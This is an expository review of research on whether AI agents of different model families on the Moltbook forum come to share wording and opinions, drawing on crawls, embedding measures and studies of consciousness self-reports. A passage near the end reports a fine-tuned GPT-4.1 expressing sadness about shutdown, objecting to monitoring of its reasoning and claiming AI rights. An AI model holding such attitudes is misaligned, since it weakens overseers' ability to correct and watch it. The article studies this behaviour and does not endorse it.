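# Convergence of vocabulary and stance between AI model families in shared agent forums

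## Mixed agent forums and the ways their members can come to sound alike

An agent forum is a website where AI agents, rather than people, write the posts and replies. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it read, post and act repeatedly, usually with a persona that its operator (the person who set it up) has chosen. A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama, and a mixed forum is one whose posting agents run on models from several families. Agents on such forums often write about themselves, including whether they are conscious, whether they have rights and how they relate to humans. Over time, a Claude agent and a GPT agent might adopt each other's words and opinions, or they might keep writing as they would have alone. Comparing their posts is not enough to show whether they influenced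 each other, because they can sound alike for other reasons.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, the main case, opened at the end of January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, such as m/philosophy, where they also comment on each other's posts, reply to comments, and vote. The feed can rank posts by score, so votes affect which posts other agents read next. People are only supposed to watch, but nothing reliably stops them from posting through an agent's account.

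*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports about 65,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an older AI-only network. Moltbook registered millions. Moltbook's agents often discuss their own nature. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) sorted about 2.5 million posts and comments by subject and put 22.5% under identity, a label that covers memory, consciousness and existence.

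Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its co-founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The data in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) end on 6 October 2026, when the forum was still running and receiving roughly 10,000 new posts a day. By then, the number of agents active in a week had fallen to less than a tenth of its launch peak of about 124,000.

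### How an agent produces a post

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working as a personal assistant on the operator's own machine. To enrol an agent, the operator sends it a link to a file on Moltbook's site, skill.md. Willison (2026) examined this file during launch week in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It contains commands for registering, reading and posting, and an instruction to add a recurring task to the agent's checklist. The task is to fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server every four hours or more and follow it. On 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

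When the timer fires, OpenClaw assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives before it writes anything. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this input for one representative agent in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. General system instructions came first, at about 9,600 tokens, followed by descriptions of the available tools at about 8,000. The operator's configuration files, which include SOUL.md for the agent's persona and tone and IDENTITY.md for its name and self-description, added about 3,400. A record of the agent's activity on Moltbook added 3,750, and the forum's current instructions added about 500. The total was roughly 25,300 tokens before the agent had read any posts.

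Then the agent fetches the feed, which adds other agents' posts and comments to the model's input. The model writes its text in one call, and the software sends it to Moltbook.

An agent encounters other agents' words mainly in its feed. It can also encounter them in its memory files, if it saved something it had read. The relevant text is usually a single post with little conversation around it. Of the 3.5 million comments that *Interaction Theater* (2026) covers, 95% answer the post directly and 5% answer another comment.

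Dube and colleagues inspected how the software lays out an agent's input and concluded that persona files and instructions mainly determine what agents write. A 200-token post makes up less than 0.8% of that input, but this is weak support for their conclusion, because a model asked to answer the post can write about it however long the rest of the input is. A better test would be to swap the persona file or withhold the feed and compare the output.

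The inspection does show how much text agents share before any contact. They all fetch the same heartbeat.md. Many also start from OpenClaw's stock SOUL.md, whose principles include "have opinions" and "be genuinely helpful", as *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) records. Two agents that have never read each other's posts can write alike because the same sentences appear near the top of their inputs.

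The forum's instructions affect what agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and looked at activity before and after six changes. After Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After a redesign around 1 March, which included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Vocabulary stayed uniform across the submolts through all six changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the models themselves. They may be right, but none of the changes included an instruction to word things differently, and the agents shared templates and a feed throughout.

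Outsiders cannot directly check which model wrote each post. The configuration files stay on the operator's machine, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, and one agent may run on more than one model. Evidence from Moltbook is therefore observational and mostly lacks model family labels, whereas researchers running a controlled experiment know which model wrote each line.

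### Why the counts differ

Moltbook's homepage showed 32,912 agents on 30 January. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites the site's figure of over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. Registering took one call to the site's programming interface and no proof of identity, so that total is weak evidence of how many agents ever wrote anything. De Marzo and colleagues found that 184,909 had posted or commented by October, about 7% of the 2.6 million. They report 12% because they divide by a lower registration figure of 1.5 million. They also cite the security firm Wiz, which traced those 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 human operators.

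Researchers study the forum's language using crawls, which are copies that a program collects by querying the site repeatedly. Several groups reuse the archive that Gautam, Olstad and colleagues describe in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). It has tables for agents, posts, comments and submolts, but no column for the model behind each agent. Studies that use other crawls include *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which examines token trading and discourse on the site, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares the site with Reddit.

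| Crawl | Data up to (2026) | Posts | Comments | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 5,400 |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 29 March | 2.2 million | 11.3 million | 19,800 |
| Gautam and colleagues | 14 April | 2.6 million | 1.2 million | 6,730 |
| *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | 31 July | 3.3 million | 17.7 million | 7,240 |
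| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | 33,324 |

The end date explains most of the growth in posts, but it does not explain why the Archive has only about a tenth of the comments that another crawl had collected two weeks earlier. The Archive's collector began fetching comments only on 2 February and then hit the site's request limit. Of the posts listed as having comments, only 23.8% have any in the Archive, so a study that uses it to examine how agents answer each other covers a small part of their replies. The Archive's coverage of posts is better. The collector could fetch 36,000 posts a day, and a typical day in March and April had 20,421, though during the spike of 9 February it caught fewer than one in ten.

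The numbers in the submolt column probably vary widely because some crawls list every community and others list only those with usable posts. The dataset in *MoltNet* (2026), for example, has 18,244 communities before filtering and about 5,000 after.

Counts of agents that write are much steadier. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports 175,036 at the end of March. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 179,062, using a later export of the Archive that runs to 6 May. By October the number was about 185,000, so most of the agents that ever wrote on Moltbook had arrived by spring.

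Spam is the bigger worry for anyone measuring shared wording. De Marzo and colleagues identified and excluded 33,578 posts, 0.8% of the total, that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. Those threads hold around 10 million comments, about half of everything the crawl stored. A study that kept them would find a great deal of agreement on Moltbook, but nearly all of it would come from a handful of accounts repeating themselves.

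### Words, positions, and what counts as convergence

An agent's idiom is its habitual vocabulary and phrasing. Its stance is the position its text takes on a stated claim, such as "AI agents deserve rights". Either can change without the other. Suppose a Claude agent writes, "Every reset is a molt, and whatever can molt deserves rights." A GPT agent that has always said "restart" and denied that software has rights answers, "A molt doesn't give a program rights." The GPT agent has borrowed the word and kept its position. Had it answered, "A restart is a loss, and I now think agents deserve some protection", it would have kept its word and changed its position. Someone counting uses of "molt" would detect the influence in the first case but miss the change of position in the second.

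Similarity is any likeness between texts, whatever its cause, while convergence is an increase in likeness over time caused by contact. If Claude and GPT agents use the same phrase on their first day, their language is similar. If they use it more in the second month, convergence is one possible explanation, but a new instruction file or a different set of posters could also explain the increase. Li, Li and Zhou define AI socialization in a similar way, counting a change in an agent's behaviour only if sustained interaction caused it, beyond the drift that would have occurred anyway.

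Li, Han and colleagues use the word "convergence" less strictly, for any rise in similarity within a submolt, and they found such a rise in a number of specialised submolts. However, the agents that stayed for a long time had not grown more alike. Newcomers had tended to arrive already sounding like the community they joined, so the rise was not convergence in the stricter sense.

### Measuring likeness with embeddings

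Much of this research relies on embedding similarity. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the product of their lengths, so that only direction counts. Take three invented posts with vectors of just two numbers: A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. For A and B, the sum is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.96, so the two posts are very similar. For A and C, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Real vectors have more numbers; all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model that several Moltbook studies use,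 produces 384 per text.

Dube and colleagues used this measure to compare comments with the posts they answer and found a mean of only 0.23 for direct comments. Agents on Moltbook often do not stay close to what they have just read, although the average includes many filler and promotional comments.

A forum's average post can stay very stable even when its agents write differently from one another, so a study's result depends on whether it compares averages or individual posts. Suppose one agent writes a post represented by the vector (1, 0) on Monday, another writes one represented by (0, 1), and both do the same on Tuesday. The average vector is (0.5, 0.5) on both days, so the similarity between the daily averages is 1. But comparing each Monday post with each Tuesday post gives similarities of 1, 0, 0 and 1, a mean of 0.5. Li, Li and Zhou found this kind of gap on Moltbook. After the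 launch period, the daily averages were almost identical from one day to the next, while individual posts remained quite unlike each other.

Embeddings are also a poor measure of stance. The Claude agent's post about molting and the GPT agent's rebuttal share a subject and several words, so their embeddings would probably be close even though the agents disagree. A study of stance has to classify the claims in each text.

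### Five sources of likeness

Besides shared instructions and templates, five processes can make agents' posts alike. Models from different families may have learned the same habits in training, which is called a shared prior. An agent may shift towards the style or words of the agent it is answering, which linguists call accommodation. When two models talk, one may shift more than the other, so they end up closer to one family's usage than to a midpoint. The forum's average may change because different agents are posting, or the same agents are posting more or less, even if no agent changes how it writes; this is a composition effect. Finally, an agent may save what it has read to a memory file and carry another agent's phrases into later threads, including ones where the other agent never posted.

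## Likeness that comes from training, before the agents meet

Two models can share habits before they exchange any text. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer steers the model towards the kind of answer the company wants, often by collecting ratings of answers and making the highly rated kind more likely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their models separately, but they probably use much of the same text, and their methods are similar.

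Language models now write some of the text on the web, and developers also use them to write training text (synthetic data). Either way, a phrase common in GPT models' output can reach a Qwen model without the two exchanging a message. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) name shared data and synthetic text as possible causes of the likeness they measured between models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They could not confirm either cause because developers keep their training details private.

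Ratings may narrow the range of answers further. Jiang and colleagues compared people's ratings with scores from reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched people's ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that reward models score one answer higher even when people rate the answers about the same, and that a model trained on those scores will overuse the higher-scoring answer. If several developers' reward models give the same answers higher scores, their models will end up overusing the same answers.

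Science fiction about robots waking up and philosophy papers about inner experience provide plenty of ready-made language for discussing machine minds. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models to choose a creative writing prompt purely for their own enjoyment. The models most prone to denying preferences or experience kept choosing thresholds, libraries of unrealised possibilities, and erasure. DeTure considers this consciousness talk in disguise, but a simpler explanation is that these themes are staples of literary fiction. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) similarly attributes the human-sounding diary entries of OLMo, an open model, to the people's diaries in its training text.

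### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and selected 100 of them. They put each request to more than 70 models, 50 times per model, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. This was a controlled experiment with known models, and no model saw another's answers, so contact between models cannot explain any of the likeness.

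The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison sets the baseline too low. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reexamined the answers of 43 of the original models, comparing pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was already 0.70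 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas.

Some likeness remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. For repeated answers from the same model, Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2%, two to three times as many, but that is little evidence of likeness between families. The between-model averages of 0.71 to 0.82 can be roughly compared with the floor of about 0.7. The least similar models are barely above it, and the most similar are about 0.1 above it.

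Counting ideas is a way to measure likeness without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% in the original 43-model data. Models from different developers therefore often produce the same metaphor, but it is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and there is no matching set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

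The models were still partly distinguishable. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. That number would be 1 if the models were completely distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if nothing in the answers indicated which model wrote them.

Instructions can make models' answers less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers that a labelling model could classify. An operator's persona file might have a similar partial effect on an agent in a forum.

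### Does a mixture of families widen the discussion?

If each family has its own habits, a forum with several families should produce more varied discussion than one model talking to itself. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It compares discussions among people on Reddit, agents on Moltbook, and simulated agents that all ran on GPT-5.2.

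The simulation used GPT-5.2 to continue each of 120 Reddit threads for 15 comments. In one version the model had no persona. In another, it wrote each comment as one of 68 personas, which combined a writing style found among real Reddit users with an age group and a gender. The measure of breadth was the average similarity between the first 15 comments in each discussion, where a lower number means a broader discussion.

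| Subject | People on Reddit | Moltbook | GPT-5.2 with personas | GPT-5.2 without personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and computing | 0.253 | 0.328 | 0.447 | 0.595 |
| Gaming and esports | 0.220 | 0.272 | 0.458 | 0.548 |
| People and relationships | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.521 | 0.560 |
| Entertainment and pop culture | 0.180 | 0.312 | 0.406 | 0.463 |
| Overall | 0.225 | 0.321 | 0.458 | 0.541 |

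Personas closed about a quarter of the gap between plain GPT-5.2 and people, and Moltbook closed nearly three fifths of the remaining gap. These numbers come from a different embedding model than the Hivemind studies used, so the 0.458 here is not comparable with their 0.71.

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that Moltbook's mixture of model families may help explain its breadth. That is plausible, but their Moltbook evidence is observational and does not compare families, and Moltbook differs from the simulation in other ways. They did not match the 485 Moltbook threads to the Reddit posts. Moltbook's communities formed around agents' interests, while the simulation put every agent into a thread that someone else had chosen. Moltbook's operators also write their own persona files, which may vary more than the simulation's 68 personas, all made from one recipe.

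Each simulated agent also read the whole thread before it wrote, so it could pick up wording from other agents' comments, whereas Moltbook comments mostly answer the post directly. Moltbook may therefore be broader because its agents respond less to each other, rather than because it mixes model families. Isolating the effect of mixing would require running the same posts and personas twice, once with a single family and once with several.

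On a scale of tone where higher means more positive, however, people on Reddit averaged 0.14, GPT-5.2 with personas 0.22 and Moltbook 0.34. Moltbook also had the lowest toxicity score, 0.013 against 0.108 for people. Mixing model families may add variety, but it has not made the agents sound less agreeable. Similar preference training is a likely reason, since every major developer rewards politeness.

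### Conventions that emerge and conventions that leak

Even in a controlled experiment, it can be hard to tell whether agents agree because of their training or because of contact with each other. In a 2025 dispute over this problem, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) wrote *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* to defend their experiment, in which language models played a naming game. A program repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent picked a word or letter from a short list. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent saw only its own past rounds, yet whole populations of Llama agents, and of Claude agents, came to use the same word. The researchers call such a convention emergent because it arises from local encounters without a central authority imposing it.

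Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first was that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list down to the matched word after a success, which makes later matches on that word more likely whatever the model does. The larger objection was data leakage, which means testing a model on something that was already in its training text. Social scientists have written about coordination games for decades, so the agents might have been reproducing a known result.

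To check, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup reminded them of, what the best move was after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would settle on one word. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the words would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure. A researcher would need a game that does not appear in the training text.

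Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models had misunderstood the game. When they asked whether the opponent was one player or a population, every model always answered one player. For two players, sticking with the first successful word is the best strategy. In a population, this rule, which the models learned in training, would have prevented the outcome that the experiment produced, because different pairs would succeed with different words and then keep using them. They defend cutting the list as a standard part of the naming game that works locally and favours no particular word.

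They also point to results that leakage does not easily explain. Small groups of agents that always used a rival word could overturn an established convention. A population of Llama 3.1 agents once abandoned its convention without such a group. Populations also favoured certain words even when agents tested individually before interacting had no preference. The favoured word and the strength of the preference varied by model.

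Flint Ashery and colleagues have the stronger argument about which word wins, since an agent cannot learn from a textbook whether its population will choose F or J. Training may still explain why the models are ready to coordinate at all, which is a narrower version of Barrie and Törnberg's point. The favoured words suggest that training and interaction also work together. A tendency from training that is too weak to show in an agent tested alone can become visible once agents have a history of encounters. This is a problem for anyone who uses solo answers as a baseline for a forum. The experiment does not show what happens between families, because each population ran on one model. It also awarded points for matching, which Moltbook does not do.

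### How a common prompt produces common answers

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the text in its input. Two models with similar training will give high probability to many of the same words when they receive the same input.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the similarity between answers depended heavily on the question. Answers to unrelated questions were almost equally similar whether the same model wrote both (0.111) or different models did (0.109). Answering the same question raised similarity to about 0.7, even when the ideas differed.

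Suppose a Moltbook post asks whether an agent survives a memory reset, and twenty agents reply after reading only that post. Their comments will share words such as "memory", "continuity" and "self" because the same post influenced them all, even though none of the agents influenced another. Shared instructions work the same way, except that they apply in every thread. *Consciousness Cluster*, a post about models that claim to be conscious, quotes these lines from OpenClaw's stock persona file: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent of any model family that starts from this file already has a reason to write about its own identity when it first opens the feed.

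This may explain why Chakraborty and colleagues found that Moltbook agents often turned threads about entertainment or relationships to AI identity or meaning, while people on Reddit discussed particular shows, songs and dates. Agents could have learned this habit from one another on the forum, but they could equally have arrived with it, since their instructions already address them as agents.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested a common prompt under controlled conditions. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked each model what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, and the other five models in every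 trial. After a prompt about Roman history, six of the seven never reported one.

They also asked the models to describe their current state in exactly five adjectives. The answers had an average similarity of 0.657 after the self-focus prompt, which instructed the models to attend to themselves, 0.628 after Roman history, 0.603 with no lead-in, and 0.587 after a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness. The instructions in a forum thread may therefore affect how similar agents' answers are more than its topic does.

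Berg and colleagues call the result convergence. They reason that developers trained the models independently on different text, so the similarity may come from a common state that the models fall into. That independence is doubtful, because the developers probably share much of their text. The instruction also resembles a guided meditation, a genre with its own vocabulary of presence and awareness. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be drawing on people's introspective writing. Similar language appears when two copies of Claude talk freely, but in this study each model answered alone, and one prompt was enough to make the families more alike.

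### What each family says about its own consciousness

A model's answer when asked whether it is conscious clearly reflects its developer's choices in post-training. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) put the question to eight models in new chat windows in March and April 2026, and prints one answer from each. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 answered that they did not know. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered no. Comșa thinks post-training very probably accounts for such denials.

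Anthropic's practice fits that explanation. It trains Claude on a published document it calls a constitution, which, according to *Who Put the I in AI?*, instructs Claude to stay uncertain about its consciousness. OLMo had no such instruction and denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. However, a formatting instruction that gave no hint about consciousness reversed a third of its answers.

Larger tests have mostly found the same denials. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS (OpenAI's openly released line) models more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. Models of all sizes consistently denied being sentient. Kaiser and Enderby also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect whether the denials conflicted with what the models represented as true,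 and found no clear evidence of a conflict.

The wording of a question can change how model families rank by how often they deny having preferences or experience. DeTure ran about 40 conversations with each model and recorded denials when the model chose a writing prompt it would enjoy and again when it described the quality of its own thinking. Qwen 3.5 models denied having preferences or experience in 82–95% of conversations at both points. GPT-5.1 went from 5% to 85%, Kimi-K2.5 from 2.5% to 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 50%. DeTure, who wrote the paper with Claude's help, argues that developers should stop training models to deny experience. The counts don't rely on that argument, though they may be affected by how another language model classified the denials.

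Models within a family can differ as much as models from different families. When Berg and colleagues asked about experience with no lead-in, Claude 4 Opus reported having it in every trial, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did. A baseline for a Claude agent therefore has to come from the version that the agent runs on.

The models give different answers but use much of the same vocabulary. In Comșa's examples, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all say they have no light on inside. Grok says it has no sense of "what it is like" to be itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 leave open whether there is "something it is like" to be them. Philosophers associate this wording with Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. If these answers appeared in one Moltbook thread, a reader could easily conclude that the agents had copied each other.

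Training may also lead different families to associate the same opinions with each other. *Consciousness Cluster* trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings. The model then sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning and asserted that AI systems deserve moral consideration, although none of this was in the examples. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 moved in the same direction, but less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 already expressed similar views without extra training. Instructing GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than the training. A GPT agent whose persona file includes such an instruction could therefore start defending AI rights on a forum even if no other agent had persuaded it.

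## How an agent takes on the words of the thread it is answering

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's accent, pace and wording. In the 1970s the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began to develop a theory of this habit, later named communication accommodation theory. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) describes three things a speaker can do. In convergence, speakers become more like the person they are talking to. In divergence, they emphasize the differences. In maintenance, they keep their own style whatever the other person does. Convergence in this sense is one speaker's shift within a conversation. This form of accommodation can happen in every thread without the forum's members growing more alike overall.

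Suppose a post calls a memory reset a "molt", and the agent answering it normally writes "restart". The agent could converge by switching to "molt", maintain its style by using "restart" as often as usual, or diverge by using "restart" more often than usual.

### What carries over to a model

According to the theory, people converge to be liked or understood, and diverge to show that they belong to a different group. A language model has no obvious need for approval and no group to defend. Approval may still have shaped it during training, since developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer answers that use their own words. But an agent on Moltbook gains nothing socially by matching the wording of the agent it answers.

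The theory's description of behaviour does carry over. It separates what speakers do (linguistic accommodation) from what they intend (psychological accommodation). Gallois and colleagues recount a study of pairs with unequal status in which the two differed. The lower-status speakers talked faster and in a more standard accent, while the higher-status speakers slowed down and became less standard. Both groups thought they were converging, but the lower-status speakers were adjusting to a stereotype of how important people talk. Similarly, an agent on a forum might write the way its training leads it to expect AI agents to write, regardless of how the posts in front of it are written.

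Accommodation also appears where the writer has no social reward to gain. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) reports it in film scripts, where one writer invents both sides of the conversation. Characters' replies echoed small features of the previous line, such as its use of articles. If writers reproduce accommodation simply because conversations sound that way, a model that has learned to predict dialogue could do the same. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) still lists accommodation between machines as a question for future research.

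### How copying works inside a model

A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model is predicting the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called an induction head. When the current token has appeared before, the head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a post contains the phrase "shed the old shell" and a reply reaches "shed the old", an induction head can find the earlier "old" and raise the probability of "shell". This works even on random sequences of tokens, so an agent can copy a phrase that another agent has just invented and that was not in its own training text.

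Models can also copy a meaning without the wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They found attention heads that copy token by token, and others, called concept induction heads, that copy whole words as units of meaning. When they switched off the token heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Asked to copy a sentence, it paraphrased it. When they switched off the concept heads instead, it got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy verbatim. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

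An agent that reads about molting may write "molt" or "shed its old self". A count of the word "molt" would include only the first.

Models also pick up patterns such as sentence structure from the text they are given, an ability called in-context learning. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect depends on the text staying in the model's input. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, tested this ability on grammar. They gave each of 17 GPT-4o agents a different writing style and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. They then checked whether the grammatical structures one agent used in the second half of a conversation had been used by its partner in the first half. For comparison, they looked for the same structures in the first half of an unrelated conversation.

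For a grammatical structure of average frequency, the odds of finding it were about 22% higher in the partner's text than in the unrelated text. The same analysis of 650 telephone calls between people gave about 26%. In 506 further conversations between one pair of agents, the agents' grammar gradually grew more alike, changing most at the start. This is good evidence of accommodation because the comparison removes the similarity the agents already had from running on the same model and discussing the same topic in every conversation. However, the evidence comes from self-play, and a GPT agent might respond differently to Claude.

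### Measuring accommodation turn by turn

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used a measure that shows who is accommodating whom. For a speaker A, a replier B and a marker t, such as a negation, the score is:

C(B→A, t) = P(B's reply has t, given that A's turn has t) − P(B's reply has t)

In an invented thread, agent B answers agent A 40 times. Sixteen of A's posts contain a negation, and B uses one in 12 of its 16 replies to them, or 75%. Eight of B's other 24 replies contain a negation, so the overall rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, which means B uses negations more often than usual when A has just used one. If B had used a negation in only four of its 16 replies to A's negations, but still in 20 replies overall, the score would be −0.25, which indicates divergence. A score of zero indicates maintenance.

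B's own habits don't raise the score, so an agent that puts a negation in nearly every reply scores close to zero, even if its posts often match A's. A's accommodation to B has a separate score, which matters because one model may shift much more than the other.

If all 40 of A's posts had contained a negation, however, B's two percentages would be identical and the score would be zero, whatever B did. On a forum where almost every post mentions memory or agents, the measure therefore cannot detect accommodation on those words.

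Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee counted function words, which are mostly not tied to a topic, in about 220,000 exchanges from 617 films. All nine classes they counted, including articles, pronouns, prepositions and negations, had positive scores, though Twitter users scored higher than film characters. To check whether a shared topic explained the result, they compared each line with the other character's reply one exchange later, when the topic was probably the same. The scores fell, sometimes sharply, so the immediately preceding line had an effect beyond that of the shared topic.

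Matching another speaker's words in this way does not imply agreement. In a pilot study of 24 couples from romantic comedies, quarrelling couples matched each other's use of "a", "an" and "the" more than peaceful couples did, although the sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

### Models answering people

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had models take over one side of existing conversations. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a set of everyday dialogues written for English learners, from film scripts, and from interviews on the American radio network NPR. A model read at least five turns and then wrote the next reply. The researchers compared that reply with the turn before it, and did the same with the original human reply and a random line from elsewhere in the dataset.

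The study tested eight sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, each as a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow requests. The table shows results on DailyDialog for the largest model of each family. The function-word score is higher when two turns use the nine classes of function words at similar rates.

| Who wrote the reply | Function-word match | Overlap in names | Words repeated from the previous turn |
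|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 0.538 | 0.015 | 24% |
| Random line | 0.505 | 0.001 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.571 | 0.017 | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.528 | 0.039 | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.566 | 0.020 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.493 | 0.067 | 24% |

In all 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models repeated more names than random lines did, and in 38 of them the models repeated significantly more words than people did. Base models generally matched the previous turn more closely than instruction-tuned models, except that on DailyDialog and the film scripts, instruction-tuned models repeated names much more than people or base models did. In the radio interviews, people often repeated names, and most models repeated them less than people did.

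Some of these differences have little to do with accommodation. The largest base Llama model appeared to match people's use of quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", because it used few of them and so did most of the turns it was answering. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the original speaker in 47% of its replies, which probably lowered its match with the previous turn. A match score therefore reflects both how a model responds to a particular turn and how it writes in general.

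Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. On most measures, the reply resembled the turns of the speaker the model had replaced more than those of the other speaker, as people's replies did. An agent whose input includes its own old posts may likewise stay close to its own style. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models match their context because they learned from complete documents, often by a single author, in which the style stays consistent. That would explain why base models match their context most, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

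Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied the coordination measure to WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The evidence is observational, but the models are known to be GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Blevins scored function words and 100 common nouns, most of which have synonyms the writer could have chosen instead. For comparison, Blevins used two sets of English conversations between people, DailyDialog and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

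| Who is replying, in English | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| A user to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

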